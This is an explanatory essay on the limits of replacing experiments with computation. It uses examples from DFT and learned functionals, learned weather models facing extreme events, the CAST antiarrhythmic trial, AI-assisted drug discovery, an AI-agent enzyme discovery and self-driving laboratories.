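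| Electrons in the calculation | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Some newer GW programs scale as N³, so better algorithms can reduce the numbers in the last column. But a calculation can still take far too long even if its running time doesn't grow exponentially.

The extra time makes calculations of a crystal's band gap more accurate. The band gap is a range of energies that the crystal's electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. LDA gives silicon a gap of about 0.5 electronvolts (eV), but the measured gap is 1.17 eV. In a 2006 test by Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues, an advanced form of GW did much better, but it was still wrong by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

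Part of the error for diamond arose because the calculation held the atoms still. Carbon atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which narrows diamond's gap by roughly 6%, so a perfect solution for the electrons alone would still have missed the measured value.

Greater intelligence may not be enough to find a functional that is both fast and exact. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that such a functional would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard even for quantum computers. But their proof concerns the worst cases, which may be very different from the materials people want to make. A more intelligent system might find much better approximations for those materials, though nobody can say in advance how much better.

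Rough calculations are useful in the meantime. A company that wants a new solar-cell material can calculate approximate band gaps for 10,000 candidates, discard most of them, apply a slower method to the rest and make only the best few. Luise and colleagues note that such searches often send too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large share fail.

### Learning the missing rule

Since nobody knows the exact functional, researchers have tried to learn one from examples. DeepMind released a learned functional in 2021. A DFT calculation starts with a guess at the density, uses the functional to improve the guess, and repeats this until the density stops changing, or converges. A functional that is accurate on its training examples can still fail to produce a density that converges. In a later test of DeepMind's functional on transition-metal compounds, about 30% of the calculations never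 converged.

Skala, the functional that Luise and colleagues developed at Microsoft, calculates the energy as

E = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr,

where ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with the two possible spins, and C is a known constant. If f were 1 everywhere, this would be the exchange part of the LDA energy. A neural network calculates f at each point from the density there and in the surrounding region. The form of the equation guarantees some properties that physicists know the exact functional has, so the network doesn't need to learn them.

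Skala's training data are themselves calculated. Luise and colleagues used accurate wavefunction methods to calculate about 400,000 energy differences for small systems, then trained Skala to reproduce them with much less computation. On GMTKN55, a standard set of chemistry problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), lower than that of the best functionals in the next, more computationally demanding class.

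This still falls short of chemical accuracy, the goal of about 1 kcal/mol. The difference matters because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 5, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of about 160.

Skala's developers also had to deal with a distribution shift. They did most of the training on densities from an older functional, because calculating new ones for every example would have taken too much computation. In use, however, Skala works with densities it produces itself, so they added a shorter second stage of training on those, which improved both the energies and the densities.

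Crystals are a bigger change, since the training set contained only atoms and molecules. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) tested Skala on crystals without retraining it. Skala's average band-gap error on 15 materials was 0.43 eV, much lower than that of common functionals that need a similar amount of computation. But Skala consistently placed the atoms in crystals too close together, a problem the band-gap calculations avoided by using measured distances between atoms. A network that has learned the functional from molecules may not work for crystals, even though the exact functional would work for both.

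### Learned forces between atoms

Even DFT is too slow to follow thousands of atoms for long. Researchers therefore train networks called interatomic potentials, which predict the forces on atoms from their positions without modeling individual electrons. For a single small molecule, a few hundred reference calculations can be enough to train one. Developers of general-purpose potentials use far more. Meta's Open Molecules 2025 dataset contains over 100 million DFT calculations.

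The error of such a potential has two parts:

potential − reality = (potential − DFT) + (DFT − reality).

A held-out test on more DFT calculations measures only how well a potential reproduces DFT. A potential can score perfectly and still have every error of the functional used to generate its training data. More accurate reference calculations would help, but *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) explains that they still require too much computation to produce the large datasets that broadly applicable models need.

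### Which piece of silicon?

All these calculations concern ideal materials. Even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation isn't enough to predict the properties of a real block of silicon, because a physicist doesn't know exactly what is in the block.

Some unknowns matter much more than others. Warming silicon from absolute zero to room temperature narrows its band gap by only about 4%, but replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus makes the crystal conduct electricity roughly a million times better at room temperature. The laws explain this effect very well, but we can't use them to calculate how much phosphorus a particular block contains. Somebody has to measure that amount or control it during manufacture.

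### Proteins, where measurements came first

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Simulating the folding doesn't usually require the full Schrödinger equation, because approximate forces between atoms work fairly well. But atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation must advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. By 2011, researchers with a purpose-built supercomputer had simulated the folding of a dozen small, fast-folding proteins. Nobody could do this for the many thousands of proteins biologists wanted to understand.

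DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 mostly avoided the simulation. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two amino acids that tend to change together across related proteins probably touch in the folded shape. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and DeepMind later published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

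AlphaFold's success is a fair reason not to call any calculation impossible, but it is weak evidence of how hard other problems are. People had also considered the protein problem extremely hard before a network trained on enough data found an excellent approximation, and the same might happen with the band gap. However, natural proteins are probably easier to predict than arbitrary chains, because evolution has kept those that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold also had decades of measurements to learn from, and AlphaFold 3 did much worse where few relevant measurements existed, as with damaging mutations.

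### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasters know the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A physical forecast begins with data assimilation, which combines a recent forecast with measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations to estimate the current state of the whole atmosphere. This estimate is called an analysis. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and applies the equations in small time steps. For clouds and gusts smaller than a grid cell, scientists use approximate formulas and adjust their parameters to fit observations.

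A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network M:

state in six hours = M(current state).

The network produces a ten-day forecast in 40 steps, using each prediction as input for the next. Most such networks learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical models and are often more accurate on average.

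Learned weather models still depend on physical models. ECMWF made ERA5, their training data, by correcting a physical model with observations, so calculation fills the gaps between measurements. Most learned forecasts also start from an analysis that a physical model helped to produce.

### Removing the strongest storms

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a learned model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by retraining FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that takes relatively little compute to train. They removed every training sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories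 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale.

The cut also removed a quarter of the training data. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained another version that kept all the strong storms but lost an equal amount of other data, chosen at random. Two more versions lost only the strong storms of one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The researchers trained each version five times from different random seeds and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa.

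| Strong storms in training | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All, with a random quarter of other samples removed | About the same |
| None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| None from the ocean region of the test storm | In between |

When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the reduced training set, the model predicted that it would weaken. The model was as good as the other models at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so checking only average accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

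The reduced training set still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help because they get their energy differently and have different wind patterns. Tropical storms in another ocean did help. The model could transfer what it had learned between similar storms in different places, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

For comparison, consider a law that a physical model can apply to any storm. Well above the ground, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

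g × (slope of a pressure surface) = V²/r + fV,

where V is the wind speed at distance r from the centre and f depends on latitude. At 20° latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 m/s requires a slope of 5.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 70 m/s requires 10.3. The equation gives the second figure just as easily, whether or not anyone has seen such a storm.

FourCastNet's forecasts broke the balance between wind and pressure near the centres of storms, even when its training data included strong storms. It had learned to forecast strong storms fairly well without learning this rule, much as the orbit transformer predicted planets' orbits without learning Newton's force law. Sun and colleagues therefore doubt that enforcing the rule would solve the problem on its own. They tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, but they expect the result to apply to models that learn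 in a similar way.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain around Dubai in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The highest value for that area in the training data of three learned weather models was 33 mm. Two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The third, FuXi, predicted the storm but forecast less than 33 mm of rain.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this result to the training data, which included many storms of the same type in other places with as much rain or more. They call learning from these storms "translocation" and found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms. They didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS without the distant storms, which would have been a stronger test. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event quite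 accurately.

The storm was therefore outside the range of Dubai's past weather, but inside the range of the models' training data as a whole.

### Record heat

Studies of single events can mislead. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines every case in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, counting each grid cell and time separately. The learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast, on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost all forecast lengths. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft limit.

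Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. Its learned models were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting the average of all the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 35°C and a 20% chance of reaching 41°C. The best forecast by squared error is the weighted average, 36.2°C, so even a perfect model of this kind would not forecast a record.

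This explains why such models predict too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why they were less accurate when records occurred. On the days that reach 41°C, the average forecast is 4.8 degrees too low. A single run chosen at random from the same possibilities would be right one time in five and 6 degrees too low otherwise, which also averages 4.8 degrees too low. So HRES probably had some other advantage, such as its finer grid.

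Comparing ensembles avoids the problem. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes, so a forecaster can count how many of them predict a record. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

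| Ensemble | Better Brier score than the physical ensemble for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every member's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction is a simple formula fitted to two earlier years of forecasts and outcomes. It greatly reduced the number of records that the physical ensemble missed, so calculation from known laws also benefited from examples.

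The results depend partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis each contain more than 600,000 heat records for 2022, but only about 317,000 appear in both. When checked against ERA5, the physical ensemble was better at forecasting records at some times of day. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations favored the learned ensembles, although about half of the station records were still hotter than any ensemble member had forecast.

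Together, the two studies suggest that learned models that predict a range of outcomes can forecast record heat better than the physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues looked at only one year and one variable, and don't claim to have ruled out problems with extrapolation. Forecasting a local heat record is also an easier test than forecasting a Category 5 storm with a model that has never seen a Category 3, because similar heat may have occurred elsewhere.

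### The right measurements for cyclones

Recent learned ensembles are especially good at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored, the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability density to the storm's true position than the physical ensemble did. But the model still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

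The training data are one likely cause. ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 28 km, which is too coarse to show a cyclone's peak winds, so a network can match ERA5 perfectly and still get those winds wrong. Global physical models have a similar problem. According to *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, neither networks nor global physical models are likely to predict intensity well without adjustment.

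*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) addressed this by adding measurements of the storms themselves. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, was trained on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The model predicted intensity better than a specialised physical model with a much finer grid. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

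The small database supplied labels for the quantity that forecasters wanted to predict. This is a different problem from forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data. No one has yet done an equivalent of the 2025 study of missing storms for these newer models.

### Combining laws and learning

NeuralGCM, a model that Google researchers published in 2024, uses physical equations for large-scale movements of air and a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The equations for large-scale flow are reliable, while even physical models have to approximate the small processes. NeuralGCM matched leading forecasts on several measures, but the paper also reports that it could not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. A warmer world can produce conditions outside the neural network's training distribution.

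Another approach uses physical models to create the missing examples, as robot developers do with simulators. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) proposes training on detailed physical simulations of extreme storms, because global datasets contain few of them and show them too coarsely. Sun and colleagues suggest using a fast learned model to guess which simulations are developing into rare events, so that the slow physical model can be used mainly on those. The resulting storms could then be added to the learned model's training set. They would follow the physical model's equations but also contain its errors.

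### The limit from chaos

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small differences in its state grow until they change the weather everywhere. If the initial error is e₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

e₀ × 2^(t/T),

until it becomes as large as the difference between two unrelated days. Suppose the initial error is 1% of that difference and doubles every two days. The forecast becomes useless after about 13 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend this to about 20 days, and another tenfold improvement would add only another week. The real gains are smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones.

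Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show that small changes to a weather model's initial conditions can greatly change a simulated hurricane. They searched for changes that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The changes they found produced a path like Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The search looked for a rare outcome, so it doesn't show that such a turn was likely.

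Chaos limits physical and learned models alike, but today's forecasts haven't reached the limit. WeatherNext Cyclones predicts a storm's position five days ahead as accurately as ECMWF's ensemble does 3.75 days ahead. Faster models can also run larger ensembles. Alet and colleagues used up to 1,000 members instead of the usual 50, which gives better estimates of the probability of rare events. If current measurements fit both a storm that stays at sea and one that hits New York, even a perfect model can only give the probability of each. Forecasters would need better measurements to tell which will happen.

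## Could a highly capable system do without experiments?

Weather forecasters get new measurements every few hours, but a chemist or a doctor who needs data usually has to run an experiment, which can take years. A more capable reasoner might need fewer experiments than people do, finish them sooner, or need none at all, but these are very different claims.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 vials contains a contaminant, and a one-day test shows whether a mixture of samples contains it. Testing the vials one at a time can take 1,023 tests. A better planner numbers the vials from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary. For each digit, the planner mixes drops from all the vials with a 1 in that position and tests the mixture. Together, the ten results give the contaminated vial's number in binary. No test depends on the result of another, so all ten can run on the same day.

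Planning therefore reduces 1,023 tests to ten, and running them at the same time reduces ten days to one. Nine tests can't guarantee an answer, because nine yes-or-no tests have only 512 possible sets of results. But knowledge from elsewhere can replace some of the tests. If delivery records show that the contaminant is in one of eight vials, three tests are enough.

### Theory in place of experiment

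The FAQ answer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* argues that theory and experiment can substitute for each other "to some extent". People often learn far less from an experiment than they could, as in Yudkowsky's story of the alien message. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, could also replace some experiments with approximate simulations and run others in parallel. It could compare many possible routes to a technology and choose the one that needs the least experimentation, even if people would have chosen another.

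The same answer argues that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it. Raising one of a billion equally likely hypotheses to even odds takes about 30 bits of evidence, and ten more bits raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. Someone with good reason to single out a hypothesis already has three quarters of the evidence needed to reach those odds. The FAQ's example is general relativity, which explained existing physics before anyone tested its new predictions.

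This is a good argument about the amount of evidence, but the last ten bits may have to come from a different kind of data. For example, the video of the apple tree contained no evidence about whether shaking the branches makes apples fall. The argument also assumes that people used evidence to find the hypothesis. They often think of an idea because it's familiar or elegant, and in that case they don't have the first 30 bits either.

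### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the question in a 2024 essay. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he proposes asking in the same way how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else the task needs. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the essay, lists five limits:

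- Experiments take time in the physical world.
- Some problems need data that nobody has.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or the law may require their involvement.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them. He still predicts that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. Faster thinking could not do that by itself. Suppose a drug takes four years of design and analysis and six years of experiments. Thinking 100 times faster would only cut the total from ten years to 6.04. To finish in one year, the developers would also have to cut the experiments to 0.96 years. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on fewer or faster experiments. He puts much of his hope in general tools for measuring and altering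 living things, because good tools make later experiments more informative.

The economist who writes at Marginal Revolution expects slower progress than Amodei does, because he thinks human failings, institutions and laws are tighter constraints.

Other sceptics doubt that most useful knowledge comes from research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that developers learn how to make a system reliable in important work by gradually using it there, and that safety limits how fast they can do this. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, found many rare situations by driving. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the training-environment company Mechanize, argued with Matthew Barnett in the same year that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from automating research.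 They pointed out that research needs equipment and experiments as well as researchers, and that much productivity growth comes from sources other than research.

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. It is hard to tell from this trend alone whether manufacturers learned to improve the panels by making them, or whether most of the improvements came from research that happened to go on at the same time. In the first case, a superintelligence would need factories to repeat the process, but in the second it might find many of the improvements sooner.

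Some readers of Amodei's essay had the opposite complaint, that he underrates intelligence far above the human level. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought he was assuming a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people and perhaps 100 times faster, and that he gave no argument that progress would stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he expects AI to keep getting smarter but other factors to limit what the extra intelligence achieves. Another commenter replied that this takes too much for granted. In their view, nobody can be confident that a bottleneck has no way round it when superintelligent systems could put more thought into each one than civilisation has put into any subject.

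We can sometimes be confident that a limit has no way round it, as with the nine tests on 1,024 vials. But few limits in biology come with a proof, so the commenter has a point about most of Amodei's list. The critics have not shown that ways round exist either. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* admits it has no new arguments that much greater intelligence would achieve far more. It mentions how much people already vary, which shows that some people do much more than others with the same data, but not how far the trend continues. The critics' concrete suggestions are mostly ways to do experiments faster. One critic proposes tiny machines or, failing those, humanlike robots that could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold.

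### A plausible mechanism and a harmful drug

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the premature beats. Only patients for whom they found one went on to the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to keep taking it or to take a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were taking. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and published the full results for encainide and flecainide in 1991. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows.

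| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients, mostly from the kind of event they were meant to prevent. Premature beats had predicted death among untreated patients, but suppressing them did not remove the danger. A learner that treats fever as the cause of flu makes a similar error when everyone takes a fever-reducing drug.

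The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, which they still considered promising. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it. These experts had just seen the same reasoning fail for two other drugs, but they could not tell that it would fail for moricizine.

Doctors already knew that these drugs sometimes caused irregular heartbeats, and a superintelligence might have done better by giving that risk more weight. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, and in damaged tissue a slowed signal can circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. But the superintelligence would still have had to estimate whether the harm outweighed the benefit in these patients, and hospital records were a poor guide because doctors had chosen who got the drugs.

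We can estimate how many patients an ideal reasoner would need if it saw only who died. Suppose it already knows that 3.5% of such patients die within ten months without the drug, and wants to find out whether the drug leaves that figure unchanged or raises it to 8.3%. If the drug is harmful, each treated patient provides an average of 0.036 bits of evidence, so collecting ten bits takes about 280 patients. More intelligence can't reduce that number with the same observations, but it could help by finding something more informative to measure, such as how signals travel through each patient's damaged heart.

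### Drug candidates in trials

Doctors' expectations about new drugs often turn out to be wrong. BIO, an American biotechnology trade association, and two partners found that at the success rates of 2011 to 2020, only 7.9% of drug programmes that entered human trials would reach approval. Most candidates had already done well in laboratory and animal tests. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published an early count for molecules that companies had discovered with the help of AI.

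| Stage | Main purpose | All drugs, 2011–2020 | AI-discovered molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose | 52.0% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | Look for a benefit in patients | 28.9% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in larger groups | 57.8% | – |
| Approval | Regulator's review | 90.6% | – |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can tolerate, although the two analyses may not define success in the same way. The phase 2 sample is too small to interpret with confidence, since ten ordinary candidates would produce four or more successes 32% of the time. If both AI rates held up and the later stages stayed the same, 18% of candidates would reach approval, which is more than double the old figure but still leaves most candidates failing.

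A later example is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on placebo. Groups this small can give a misleading difference, so the company still needed larger trials.

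These failure rates reflect current human knowledge and software, so they don't set a limit for a superintelligence. But they show that a good result in a dish or a mouse is weak evidence about patients. In the terms used for predictors, laboratory tests measure success under P, while the drug has to work under Q.

Feedback is much quicker for a protein that only has to stick to a chosen target. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed 1,320 such proteins for 15 targets, and that outside laboratories made and tested them. That is 88 designs per target, so the company relied on the tests to find which ones worked. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most discoveries made with AI so far have come in areas where people can check answers fairly quickly.

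### An enzyme system in old data

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The search used existing databases, so it is a good test of the claim that people leave a lot of information unused in data they already have.

The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. Anthropic's biologists gave the agents five examples and asked them to look for interesting new ones, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, equivalent to 2.3 years of continuous work by one agent. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the agents examined more than 200,000 enzymes, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidates, and wrote up the best 20 in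 detail.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how one agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA beside an enzyme's gene. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern is a row of units about 200 DNA letters long, next to the enzyme's gene and a partner gene. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary search software would miss such a pattern because it looks only for features specified in advance, and that human experts can't read billions of sequences.

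Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He came across them in 2022, and in 2023 a company he advised filed a patent covering the enzymes. His group had not published its findings, but he had used Claude throughout the work. According to The Irish Times, he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the systems with Claude. His group had also told Claude about its analysis of a 2022 experiment that recorded the RNA made during infection. Anthropic's agents retrieved data from the same experiment.

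Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that the company had taken his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he considers it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished results. The company's records of the agents' sessions can be used to tell when an agent noticed the repeats, but not easily whether something in its training had made it more likely to look there.

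The dispute matters more for how much credit Claude deserves than for whether existing data were enough. Mestre's group had also analysed the 2022 recordings, which somebody else had made for another purpose, so in either account researchers found the pattern without a new experiment. But they could only do so because other people had already collected and sequenced DNA from oceans, soil and many other places. Physical laws couldn't have replaced those samples, because they determine how an enzyme behaves once it exists but not which enzymes evolution has produced.

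Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. The repeats might guide the enzyme to particular genes, as they do in CRISPR, or they might have some other function. Anthropic's chief executive called the result preliminary, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carry out all the company's laboratory experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. In this case, AI shortened the search for a question worth testing, but the test still has to be done.

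### How many experiments better planning saves

Self-driving laboratories offer more direct measurements. In one of these, a statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Software chooses an experiment that looks either promising or informative, robots carry it out, and the result updates the model. Researchers often report the acceleration factor,

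(experiments a simple strategy needs) / (experiments the planner needs),

for reaching the same result.

In 2020, engineers at Boston University used such a system to print plastic structures, crush them and look for the toughest design. It found good designs with almost 60 times fewer experiments than a search through a regular grid of possibilities. That reduction was unusually large. A 2025 review by Adedire Adesiji and colleagues found a median acceleration factor of 6 in published work, equivalent to running 100 experiments instead of 600. The factor was higher when there were more quantities to adjust.

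The saving is often measured against random choices, and an experienced chemist would do better than that, so the saving over an expert is probably smaller. On the other hand, most of these systems used simple statistical models that contained little chemical knowledge. A system trained on the literature could start with better guesses, so the saving could exceed a factor of 6.

People can also run more experiments when experiments become cheaper. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside cells. The system cut the cost by 40% by testing more than 36,000 mixtures.

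Robots don't remove the problem of interpreting results either. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. They attributed the error partly to the automatic analysis, which had misidentified the products. Newer models may be better at this step. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw files on the purity of two compounds, and it finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. In the reported comparison, it found a purity of 96.4%, and the laboratory had found 96.33%.

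Such analysis saves time after an experiment, but somebody still has to do the experiment. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Even perfect robots wouldn't remove every delay. If a drug might cause harm after five years, a trial has to follow patients for five years unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the harm. CAST showed that a sign that seems reliable can be badly misleading.

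### When no experiment is needed

Mathematics needs no experiments. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that after the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000. Calculation from known laws can sometimes replace an experiment too.

A reasoner can even skip an experiment without knowing the answer, if the same action is best under every remaining possibility. If a chemist needs only 100 of the 1,024 vials and the contaminant must be in one of eight, the chemist can leave those eight on the shelf and test nothing. Similarly, a braking system that always allows for the most slippery road doesn't need to measure friction. A capable reasoner could find many more plans of this kind than people do.

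Doctors in 1985 had no such plan for heart-attack patients. Patients would die if doctors withheld drugs that worked or prescribed drugs that were harmful. A superintelligence could have avoided the trial only if the existing data, properly understood, already showed whether the drugs helped or harmed. If the data fitted both possibilities about equally well, it would have had to recommend a trial too, though perhaps a smaller one.
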